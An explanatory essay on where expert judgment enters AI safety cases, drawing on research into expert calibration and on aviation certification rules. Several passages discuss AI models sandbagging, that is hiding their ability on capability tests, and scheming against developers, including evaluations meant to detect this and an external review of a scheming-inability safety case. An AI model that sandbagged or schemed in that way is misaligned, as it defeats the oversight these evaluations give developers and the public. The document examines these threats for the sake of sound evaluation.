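# Which parts of an AI safety argument can rest on expert judgment

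## Where judgment enters a safety argument

A safety argument gives the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers write them for reactors, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 some developers of advanced AI models have begun to write them too. Test results and proofs establish some of the steps. Others depend on a qualified person's conclusion from the results, for instance that the tests were hard enough. This is called engineering judgment in certification and expert judgment in the wider literature on risk. The US nuclear regulator has had written guidance on it since 1996. There is no agreement yet on which steps of an AI safety argument can rest on it.

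### Claims, evidence and inference

A safety case, the most formal kind of safety argument, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has three kinds of parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot find software flaws better than a beginner can". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test log or a proof. The inference is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

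Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) rely mainly on two forms of inference in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, so that "no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes a separate claim for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar, so that a model that fails a set of hacking puzzles counts as poor at real hacking. Each inference holds only if a further statement, which they call a side-claim, is true. In these examples, the list of attacks has to be complete, and the puzzles have to resemble the real task. Much of the judgment in a safety case concerns whether these side-claims are true. Along with the argument, a careful author lists its defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or an inference might be wrong.

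*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how they spread as accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s reduced confidence in fixed design rules. In 2024 researchers proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

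Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety assurance, think AI safety cases leave out part of the argument found in other industries' safety cases. An aerospace firm argues that its product is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and tests such as firing birds at a propeller are one step among many. AI developers mostly argue, at the point of release, that testing found nothing bad. This description fits the template by Goemans and colleagues fairly well. If it holds generally, AI safety cases rely much more on judgments about testing than the cases they imitate.

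### What counts as expert judgment

An expert judgment is a conclusion that goes beyond what the recorded evidence and the rules of inference establish, and that others accept because a qualified person holds it. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for a proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It says that people usually ask experts a question because they cannot answer it by other means, and that the experts' answers bring together existing knowledge without creating any.

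The repository example shows how judgment differs from measurement, calculation and policy. Drilling a borehole and recording how easily water passes through the rock is measurement. Using the permeability and the water pressure to work out how fast water seeps through is calculation, since the laws of flow are well accepted. But a few boreholes sample only a little of a very variable rock, and undiscovered faults could make those samples misleading, so a geologist who says how permeable the whole formation is likely to be is making a judgment. How well the repository must perform is a policy decision, which the Environmental Protection Agency made in this case. Proof, which applies more to software, establishes that a statement follows from stated premises, for example that a control program can never enter a forbidden state.

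These boundaries are not sharp, as Kotra and colleagues concede, because informal judgment already goes into choosing the equations and interpreting the data. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, finds essentially no part of scientific work that does without it. As a rough test, a step rests on the record if another competent reader would reach the same conclusion from the record alone, without knowing the expert's name.

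Residual judgment is what remains in an argument after someone has applied all the required tests, analyses and rules. Judgment can also replace a test that somebody could have run, which has long worried nuclear regulators. Kotra and colleagues warn against using experts as an excuse for not gathering data. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) tells reviewers to ask the applicant for more information when the evidence or reasoning falls short, instead of filling the gap with their own judgments.

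### Four uses of judgment

People ask experts for quite different things under this one name.

The most familiar use of expert judgment is to estimate a quantity, such as a geologist's figure for permeability, how often a valve will fail, or how many puzzles a novice hacker would solve. Sometimes the true value becomes known later, and researchers can then score the expert's estimate against it. What we know about expert accuracy comes from these comparisons.

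A judgment that evidence is sufficient is harder to score, because an engineer who signs off a test programme gives no number that later events could contradict. An accident may show that the judgment was wrong. Years without an accident are weaker evidence that it was right than they might seem, because a harmless product with a poor test programme would have the same record.

Experts also judge whether a list of hazards, failure modes or types of attacker is complete. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2007), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, point out that experts in engineering design spend much of their effort structuring the problem and devising remedies, far more than the literature on risk assessment would suggest. Whoever structures the problem decides what goes on the list. No number of listed items can confirm that the list is complete, since one overlooked item would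 make that claim false. Goemans and colleagues openly assume, without offering evidence, that they have named every relevant aspect of the test tasks and every major source of underestimated ability. They call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind.

Judging that a risk is acceptable differs from the other judgments because it depends on values. In an illustrative limit from Buhl and colleagues, the yearly probability that a system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million. An expert may be able to estimate whether a system meets that limit, but engineering can't determine what the limit should be. Technical training gives nobody special authority over how much risk others should bear. Counting statements of value preference as expert judgment, as Kotra and colleagues do, hides this, though it fairly describes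 what people ask experts for.

Most schemes for classifying evidence recognise only part of this. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the evidence in them into seven classes:

- tests and user studies
- comparisons with a baseline
- quantitative risk models
- expert-derived evidence
- formal proofs
- operating records
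- analyses of a model's internal workings

The paper defines expert-derived evidence as structured professional judgment for cases where data from tests or models are incomplete. This includes formal reviews by qualified experts, exercises that play through possible failures, and forecasts. According to the paper, the evidence should draw on varied expertise, and the experts should show their reasoning and state their uncertainty. In the paper's mapping, 18 studies explicitly use expert-derived evidence, while about 40 use tests.

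That class suits estimates well but the other uses less well, because an author who judges a test to be adequate rarely lists that judgment as evidence. The judgment becomes part of the inference or a side-claim, or goes unrecorded. Counting the expert-derived items in a safety case will therefore understate how much of the case rests on judgment. Lee and colleagues also found that the studies often leave acceptability vague. A typical claim is that a system is no worse than some baseline, with no mention of whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe.

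In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that a scheming model would need at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. The evidence for this premise was labeled "expert consensus". In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) checked the two sources behind the label and found that they supported a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

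Another premise held that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It was labelled "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found that its support was a short paragraph of analogy. They gave the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 as a counterexample, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any need for stealth. Both premises were judgments, and their labels made them look firmer than that, but the labels also made them easier for the reviewers to find.

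### An inability argument in six claims

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a dangerous task. Capability elicitation uses better prompts, software tools or extra training to get the model's best performance on such a test. Sandbagging is strategic underperformance by the model, which is different from a poor result caused by weak testing. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy or a law requires stronger safeguards.

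Many of these arguments appear in risk reports, which are developers' published assessments of their safeguards and of the catastrophic risk from their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, addresses threats such as sabotage by the model one at a time and presents its arguments as numbered claims. METR (2026), an outside evaluation organisation, reviewed the part on automated research and development. A risk report is less strictly structured than a safety case, but its conclusions depend on the same kinds of steps.

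*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four grounds for calling an AI system safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures prevent it from causing one, it is trustworthy enough to behave well although it could do harm, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. An argument from inability is the simplest, so it is the best place to see how judgment enters.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a model of modest ability to the public over the internet. Following the template by Goemans and colleagues, it argues that the model cannot lift a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure such as power and water. Its evidence comes from capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. The model solves 6 puzzles out of 40. The threshold is 14, the average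 score of a group of apprentices. To get from that score to a decision to release, the developer needs six claims:

1. The threat model is complete.
2. The tests represent the threat.
3. Capability elicitation was adequate.
4. The model did not sandbag.
5. The score lies below the threshold.
6. The remaining risk is acceptable.

A developer can compare its threat model, the list of attacks it considers, with records of past incidents. It can also have a second team draw up a list independently and count what the first team missed. The claim that nothing important is missing from both lists still rests on judgment. Goemans and colleagues try to reduce this reliance on judgment by testing the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. For entirely new kinds of attack, they rely on monitoring after release. They also note that governments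 keep some attack methods secret, so even a diligent developer may be working from a partial list.

An experiment can show whether people who do well on the test puzzles also do well in realistic attacks. Someone still has to judge whether that relation carries over to real attackers and to the model, because volunteers in a study lack real attackers' motives and constraints, and the relation may not hold for a machine whose strengths differ from a person's. Evaluators under commercial pressure have a reason to choose puzzles that the model does badly on.

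**Capability elicitation.** The developer can record how the model's score on a capability test rises with each round of better prompts, tools and training, and can show that the last few rounds added little. Experts have to judge whether an untried method would add a lot. For example, a well-funded attacker may have training data that the developer has never seen.

To test for sandbagging, where a model hides its ability, the developer can train the model further on worked solutions and look for a sudden jump in the score, or check whether the score fits the trend from smaller models of the same family. Both are measurements, but their value as evidence depends on the judgment that they would detect a model hiding its ability.

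Interpreting the score is mostly arithmetic. If the 40 puzzles were a random sample of such puzzles, a score of 6 would put the model's true success rate between about 6% and 30% at 95% confidence, below the apprentices' 35%. (Puzzle sets are seldom random samples, and the apprentices' average has an error of its own.) Stricter thresholds soon require much more testing. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) gives the example of 99% confidence that a model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Showing that takes roughly 4,600 independent attempts per task with no successes, and realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. The main judgment here is the choice of 14 as the threshold, which assumes that the step from non-expert to apprentice is the one that matters.

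Experts can estimate the harm that would remain if all the other claims held, and perhaps the benefits of release, but deciding whether the benefits make that harm acceptable is a choice about values. Goemans and colleagues call this decision "a normative exercise", leave it out of their template, and presume that someone else has already made it.

All six claims are decisive, meaning that if any one is false, the conclusion fails. Only the claim about the score can be settled almost entirely by measurement, and even that score means little if the model sandbagged or the testers gave up early. For the other five, the developer can gather evidence that narrows the gap, and a qualified person then judges that the remaining gap does not matter. Which of these claims may a developer leave to such a person, and with what limits, records and outside review?

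## When experts' judgments are reliable

Five of the six claims in that inability argument ultimately rest on someone's judgment, so it matters how often such judgments are right. Psychologists and risk analysts have studied this since the 1950s. They have found that experts' reliability depends heavily on the task, and that an expert's confidence is a poor indicator of accuracy.

### Regularity and feedback

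*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions under which an expert's intuition deserves trust. The environment must be regular enough to contain signs with a stable relation to what happens next, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions despite expecting to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had spent much of his studying people who judge well under pressure, such as fire commanders.

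Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found that they were relying on a set of signs. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. People who pick stocks don't meet the regularity condition, because any public sign of a future price would already have moved the price. An environment can be regular enough to learn from and still be uncertain, as in poker, where a good bet often loses.

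Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked out and made his predictions come true.

An expert's confidence doesn't show whether their judgment is reliable. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he understood each of them, even after the training school's statistics showed that his assessments were nearly worthless. People tend to feel confident when their information is coherent, whatever its quality. Noting in a safety case that an expert was "highly confident" therefore adds very little evidence that the expert is right.

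Many professionals are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. Neither the professionals nor observers can easily tell where the skill ends. Qualifications show that someone is skilled at some tasks, but the reader of a safety argument still has to ask whether the judgment in question is one of them.

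All this concerns intuition, and it may apply less to engineers, who have usually spent weeks on analysis before they approve a design. Careful reasoning from a well-tested theory can reach cases that nobody has met before, which pattern recognition cannot do. But it only helps where such a theory exists.

### Estimates of accident risk

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) asked when experts' estimates of the risk of major accidents deserve more weight than anyone else's. They considered three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of what causes accidents, and a general talent for forecasting.

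Private information about past cases helps only if those cases resemble the next one, and major accidents are too rare and varied for that. Even insurance underwriters, in an experiment built around the mortality risks they handled at work, did only slightly better than lay people. A general talent for forecasting seems to exist, since some people repeatedly win forecasting contests. But those contests mostly covered political news, and such people can be identified only by their record, which nobody has for events that almost never happen.

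Rae and Alexander find it plausible that experts deserve special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms". Their examples include short-term weather, the spread of a fire, and the behaviour of a loaded structure. Experts' advantage is greatest when a few physical laws from one field govern the outcome, and smallest when it is unclear what the model should include. Estimating how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature is a different kind of task from predicting how governments will respond. Even this limited advantage is disputed. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong held that a little knowledge of a field improves forecasts but more adds nothing.

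Rae and Alexander also point out that even the least demanding level in standards for safety-critical systems sets a target failure rate too low for anyone to demonstrate. An expert who says that a system meets such a target will never learn whether that was right. They argue that the expert is in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it, even when the expert states a probability. It would be a mistake to read that probability as a measurement of the risk.

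Studies comparing experts with lay people often haven't matched the two groups for age, sex and education, and many never checked the estimates against a true answer. They therefore haven't established whether risk experts are more accurate than lay people, so the case against experts is weaker than it may sound.

### A forecaster, an engineer and an AI evaluator

Weather forecasters are the standard example of reliable experts. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) reports on 17,514 forecasts of rain or snow by professionals in Chicago. The forecasts were nearly perfectly calibrated, so when forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time. Forecasters repeat the same task constantly, have excellent data, soon find out whether they were right, and gain from being right. They do worse at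 forecasting hail. When a researcher asked forecasters for ranges for the average temperature several days ahead and the total rain over five days, their ranges were about as poor as those lay people give on almanac questions.

A structural engineer works in a regular environment, since steel and concrete obey well-known laws. Feedback is patchier, because laboratories often break beams but buildings seldom collapse, and a building with too little margin can stand for decades. For a familiar kind of beam, the engineer can rely on both theory and experience. For an unprecedented structure, the engineer has mostly theory, though that is still a good deal to go on. Kahneman and Klein add that structural engineers tend to know when to consult someone who works with other materials or models. They credit this to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

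Someone judging a new AI model is in a less favourable position, though this depends on the question. Scores on a given test often follow a trend across models of the same family, and an evaluator who predicts the next score can check the prediction within hours, so this is a skill evaluators can learn. But a new training method can break the trend, and signs an evaluator learned to read in last year's models may mean something different in this year's.

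Experts get less feedback on the claims a safety argument depends on most. An evaluator who judges that capability elicitation was adequate will learn of a mistake only if someone later elicits better performance from the model, and perhaps not even then. Feedback can also mislead. An evaluator who concludes that a model is weak has a reason to stop testing, and then won't see the evidence against that conclusion. If the model is sandbagging, more tests of the same kind will seem to confirm the mistake.

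Causal understanding cannot yet make up for this either. Nobody has a small set of laws that predicts what a model can do from how its developer built it, the way mechanics predicts the load a beam will bear.

### The embankment north of Boston

The best-known engineering experiment on this question concerned a highway embankment in the tidal marshes north of Boston. Mary Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven leading geotechnical engineers how much more fill the embankment could take before the clay beneath it failed. The engineers had extensive geological data, the results of test drilling, and measurements from before and during the filling, and they could use all of this in their own computational models. The clay failed after another 18.7 feet of fill was added.

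In the usual account, each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges contained it. Winkler and colleagues' retelling calls the ranges 95% intervals, which would mean the engineers were even more overconfident.

If seven engineers were well calibrated and their errors were independent, their 50% ranges would all miss only once in 128 tries. But these engineers' errors were surely not independent, because all seven judged the same embankment from the same data. A single embankment can't show how well calibrated geotechnical engineers are in general, but it is better evidence for the narrower claim that plentiful measurements and a high reputation do not prevent overconfidence.

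Engineers' probability judgments about soil are hard to check. Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023) explains that uncertainty about soil comes mostly from lack of knowledge. The clay at a given point has a definite strength, and a probability describes the engineer's belief about it. To find out whether events an engineer gives a 50% chance happen about half the time, someone has to compare many such judgments with outcomes, and engineers rarely see an embankment fail because they design embankments to stand.

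Winkler and colleagues collected several larger comparisons, and the results are uneven even within one profession. Ten experts on space systems each answered eight questions about reliability, giving ranges that should have held the true value 90% of the time. The true value fell outside in 35 of the 80 answers. Eleven atmospheric scientists answered questions about how particles disperse in air, and all eleven failed a statistical test of calibration. Of four who answered questions about how particles settle on the ground, three passed. (The questions were related to one another, so the test was harsher than it looks.)

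The reliability of doctors' judgments also varies. Nine physicians who examined 1,531 patients for pneumonia greatly overestimated the probability that they had it, while specialists in a critical care unit judged their patients' chances of survival very well. The nine physicians may have overestimated because missing a sick patient is worse than alarming a healthy one. Evaluators under commercial pressure have the opposite incentive, to underestimate risk.

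### Cooke's calibration score

In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way of scoring experts that he calls the classical model. An analyst asks each expert two kinds of question. Target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered. Calibration questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows their answers or soon will. In one study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one calibration question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016.

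The expert answers each question with three numbers: a low one that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one with a 50% chance, and a high one with a 95% chance. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions about 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest.

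Suppose an expert has answered 20 calibration questions, with these results:

| Where the true value fell | Expected share | Expected count | Actual count | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 0.05 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Between low and middle | 0.45 | 9 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Between middle and high | 0.45 | 9 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Above the high number | 0.05 | 1 | 3 | 0.15 |

Seven answers lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, where a well-calibrated expert would expect two. To score the mismatch, Cooke uses a quantity called relative information. For each bin, the analyst divides the actual share by the expected share, takes the natural logarithm, and multiplies it by the actual share. The sum over the four bins is

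0.20 ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.35 ln(0.35/0.45) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.45) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.05) ≈ 0.232.

This would be zero if the shares matched exactly. Multiplying it by twice the number of questions, 40, gives a test statistic of about 9.3. For a well-calibrated expert answering independent questions, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would get a value at least this large by chance, about 0.026.

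Twenty questions test calibration only roughly. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 has missed twice as often as expected but still scores about 0.62. A high score therefore shows only that the answers are compatible with good calibration, though a very low score is strong evidence of poor calibration.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke therefore also scores informativeness, which rises as the ranges narrow, and multiplies the two scores. Experts with a higher combined score get more weight in the pooled answer, and those whose calibration score falls below a cut-off can get no weight.

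*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies that used this method after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05, whereas only one in 20 would if all of them were well calibrated and the questions independent. The studies' organisers had selected these experts for their knowledge and asked them questions from their own fields.

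### How well people have judged AI

There is less evidence of this kind about AI, but one example is a randomised trial that METR published in 2025. In it, 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers outside the trial had also predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

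These developers had years of practice and had just done the work in question, but nobody doing a task with AI sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Experience alone therefore gave them no feedback on whether AI had sped them up. This matters for safety arguments because AI companies also ask their own staff how capable or useful a model is, as Anthropic did in a survey discussed later.

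METR's follow-up trial, reported in February 2026, shows how quickly such a result can become outdated. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Within a year, the tools had changed and the method for checking people's impressions of them had become less reliable.

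In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tested judgments about AI's abilities more directly. It asked specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, to predict future AI results. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given an 8.6% chance of this happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Knowing the field helped, but both groups expected much slower progress than there was.

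The institute's 2025 study of biological risk had a similar result. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect models to do so before 2030. Tests arranged by the institute showed that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached that level.

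Only the forecast about the test could be checked, and it was wrong by at least five years. The estimate that matters for policy, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, may never be checked. An expert who is wrong about the pace of AI can still be right about what a would-be attacker lacks, so this isn't enough reason to dismiss the estimate, but it has no track record to support it.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is more critical of forecasts of human extinction or similar catastrophes from AI. It argues that probabilities carry no authority by themselves, and that putting a number on a risk makes it look better founded than it is. The record above supports the claim that such forecasts are unreliable, but it isn't a reason to worry less about the risk, because both forecasts of AI's abilities underestimated them. METR's developers expected too much, so no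 simple correction, such as always assuming more than the experts say, would have fixed all three.

Since 2025 the institute has also run a standing panel of several hundred experts, who regularly answer questions about AI's progress and effects. Many of the questions have dates by which the answers will be known. Over time, that could give AI experts some of the feedback that weather forecasters get routinely.

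### Pooled and scored experts

Most of these failures are errors by individual experts, and a well-run panel does better. When experts err on opposite sides of the truth, averaging their answers partly cancels the errors. Suppose the true answer is 14 and two experts say 10 and 20. They are wrong by 4 and 6, but their average, 15, is wrong by only 1. According to Rae and Alexander, combining opinions is more accurate than picking one person's in almost all forecasting situations, and a simple average is often the best way to combine them. They found no evidence that more elaborate methods, such as fuzzy logic or neural networks, are more accurate.

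Cooke and colleagues present evidence that weighting experts by their scores on calibration questions improves on weighting them equally. For each of 49 studies, they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and tested the pooled answers on the rest. Score-based weighting did better than equal weighting in 42 studies, mainly because it gave narrower ranges, though its calibration was slightly worse.

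Accuracy also depends on what the analyst averages. On the ground beef question, the true number of positive samples was 200. Averaging 48 experts' middle estimates gave 533, while pooling their full ranges of uncertainty and then taking the middle gave a number close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging middle estimates was 1.65 times the error from the scored pool.

Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, and luck alone does not explain the differences in their scores. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts who each held a random mixture of the panel's answers. If luck were the whole explanation, the real panels should look much like the shuffled ones. Chance would produce two or three studies in which the real experts' average calibration score exceeded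 that of 95% of the shuffled panels, but this happened in 20 of the 49 studies.

People have disputed for decades whether that skill carries over to the target questions. In an exchange that Rae and Alexander describe, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that calibration questions mainly reward skill at expressing probabilities, so someone who knows little but hedges well can outscore a real expert. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to capture calibration, and that there is no reason to think it disappears on the target questions. The 49 studies favour Cooke, but the questions held back for testing also had known answers, so they can't show what happens on questions about events that nobody has observed.

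Pooling also can't remove an error that all the experts share, and this limit matters more for AI. If both experts in the example had guessed too high, at 16 and 20, their average of 18 would be 4 above the true value of 14, and their individual errors also average 4. In the 2022 tournament, both specialists and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so any weighted average of the two groups' forecasts would have underestimated it too.

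Agreement among experts on a panel doesn't guarantee that they are right. Winkler and colleagues describe a European exercise in which eight teams estimated how often the same reactor cooling system would fail. At first the highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. Once all the teams used the same diagram of possible failures and the same data, the difference almost vanished. Nobody knew the true rate, so the teams may have come to share the same mistakes.

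Some easier remedies work on the reasoning itself. In an experiment that Winkler and colleagues cite, people became better calibrated when they listed reasons for and against their answers, and almost all of the gain came from the reasons against. This supports listing defeaters in a safety case. Klein suggests the premortem, in which team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each take two minutes to write down why. The exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts that people might otherwise keep to themselves once an organisation has committed to a plan.

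An AI developer could also score its evaluators much as Cooke does. Before each new round of capability elicitation, every evaluator would write down a low, a middle and a high estimate of the model's score. After 20 rounds, the developer could calculate each evaluator's calibration score, and would have some reason to trust those who scored well when they say that another round would add little. The same exercise can't be run on the claim that the threat model is complete, because there is no date when the answer will be known.

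## How certification rules limit and record judgment

Regulators of aircraft, industrial plants and reactors have long had to accept expert judgments that nobody can check against an outcome. Their rules allow such judgments but limit which questions an expert may settle, and require the expert to write down the reasons in enough detail for someone else to challenge them.

### Severity classes for aircraft systems

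Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations is the general safety rule for the systems on large airliners, from hydraulics to stall warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) amended it in August 2024 and issued a new circular on how to comply, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular isn't binding, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA offers it as a supplement to the "engineering and operational judgment that form the basis of any showing of compliance". Judgment was just as central in the previous circular, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988).

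The manufacturer first lists failure conditions, which are harmful states of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors could cause. It then classifies each condition by how severe its effects would be, and the class determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | None |
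| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion |

The terms in the third column are also defined in words. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of that type.

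The figure of one in a billion comes from a rough estimate. When British regulators certified Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million for all system failures together. Checking this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, but it warns against reading the numbers as accident-rate goals. Although the limit is rough, it was set before any current project began, so an engineer who is struggling to meet it can't decide that a higher risk is acceptable.

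### Where engineering judgment is enough

The class also determines how much analysis the manufacturer has to do. For a minor condition, engineers need only appraise the design and installation to establish that the failure can't spread to other functions, then record the result. For a major condition, a good service history on similar equipment is usually enough, but the manufacturer has to list the differences between the two systems and explain why the older one's history still applies.

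Hazardous and catastrophic conditions need a detailed analysis, which usually combines numerical and qualitative methods. The FAA allows two exceptions in which "experienced engineering judgment" and qualitative analysis alone may be enough. One is for very simple, conventional installations whose function, technology and intended use all closely match those of approved systems that are already common. Engineers must base the judgment on the amount of redundancy, the separation between redundant channels, and the technology's reliability record.

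The other exception covers complex systems, but only if the manufacturer can rigorously show that the new system matches an older one in every relevant respect, including installation. The manufacturer must also show that the older design complies, which typically requires access to all of its design data. Both exceptions allow judgment to replace calculation only where there is a lot of relevant experience. An AI developer whose new model can do things no earlier model could would not qualify for either exception.

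Judgment remains necessary even when the manufacturer calculates a probability. The FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophic condition is extremely improbable, because the inputs and methods are too uncertain. If experience indicates that the condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not sufficient proof that it is extremely improbable.

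The list of failure conditions also depends on judgment. The FAA states that experienced engineers have to ensure that it is complete, and Goemans and colleagues found a claim of completeness hard to support for AI. Aviation engineers search in several ways, so a condition that one search misses may turn up in another. They ask what would happen if the aircraft lost each of its functions, then work through the functions of each system, and then look for equipment that is dangerous in itself, such as a pressure bottle. They also have to consider combinations, since several minor failures together can be catastrophic. All the relevant engineering departments should take part, and the manufacturer should discuss the list with the regulator early.

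### Questions that judgment may not settle

Engineers must assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however unlikely that seems, and must design the aircraft so that the failure would not be catastrophic. Even an expert's opinion that a part is too reliable to fail does not justify leaving out a backup.

The same principle applies to claims of independence. Suppose two hydraulic pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10 billion, but that figure is meaningless if a single fire could reach both pumps. Under the rule, the failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so unresolved doubt counts against the design.

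The single-failure rule has one narrow exception. The FAA will disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would "unequivocally conclude" that it would not happen, and the FAA itself must agree. Although the rule uses many numbers elsewhere, the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue this. A very small calculated probability could make a debatable case look settled.

The FAA also considers it infeasible to put probabilities on pilots' errors. If a design relies on the crew noticing a warning and acting on it, the manufacturer has to consult pilots, engineers and human factors specialists about whether a crew would do so in time. In complex situations, the manufacturer may have to confirm their opinion in a simulator or in flight. If the crew can't be relied on, the system or the task has to change. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise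 clear documentation of pilots' response times, and the new circular does so.

Sometimes the rules allow a judgment but limit the damage if it is wrong. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, such as a failed backup sensor. If a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe, the manufacturer must first show that adding more protection is impractical. Its reasons can include "sound engineering judgment". Even if the FAA accepts them, the probability that the latent failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must be no more frequent than about 1 in 100,000 flight hours. The combination must still meet the limit of one in a billion flight hours, so if the latent failure's probability is 1 in 1,000, the other failure must be no more frequent than about one in a million flight hours.

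### Assumptions and records

Every analysis has to identify and justify its assumptions, data and methods. If the manufacturer can't validate an assumption that the result depends on, the FAA gives it a choice between making the analysis or design more conservative and showing that the conclusion holds across the whole range of uncertainty.

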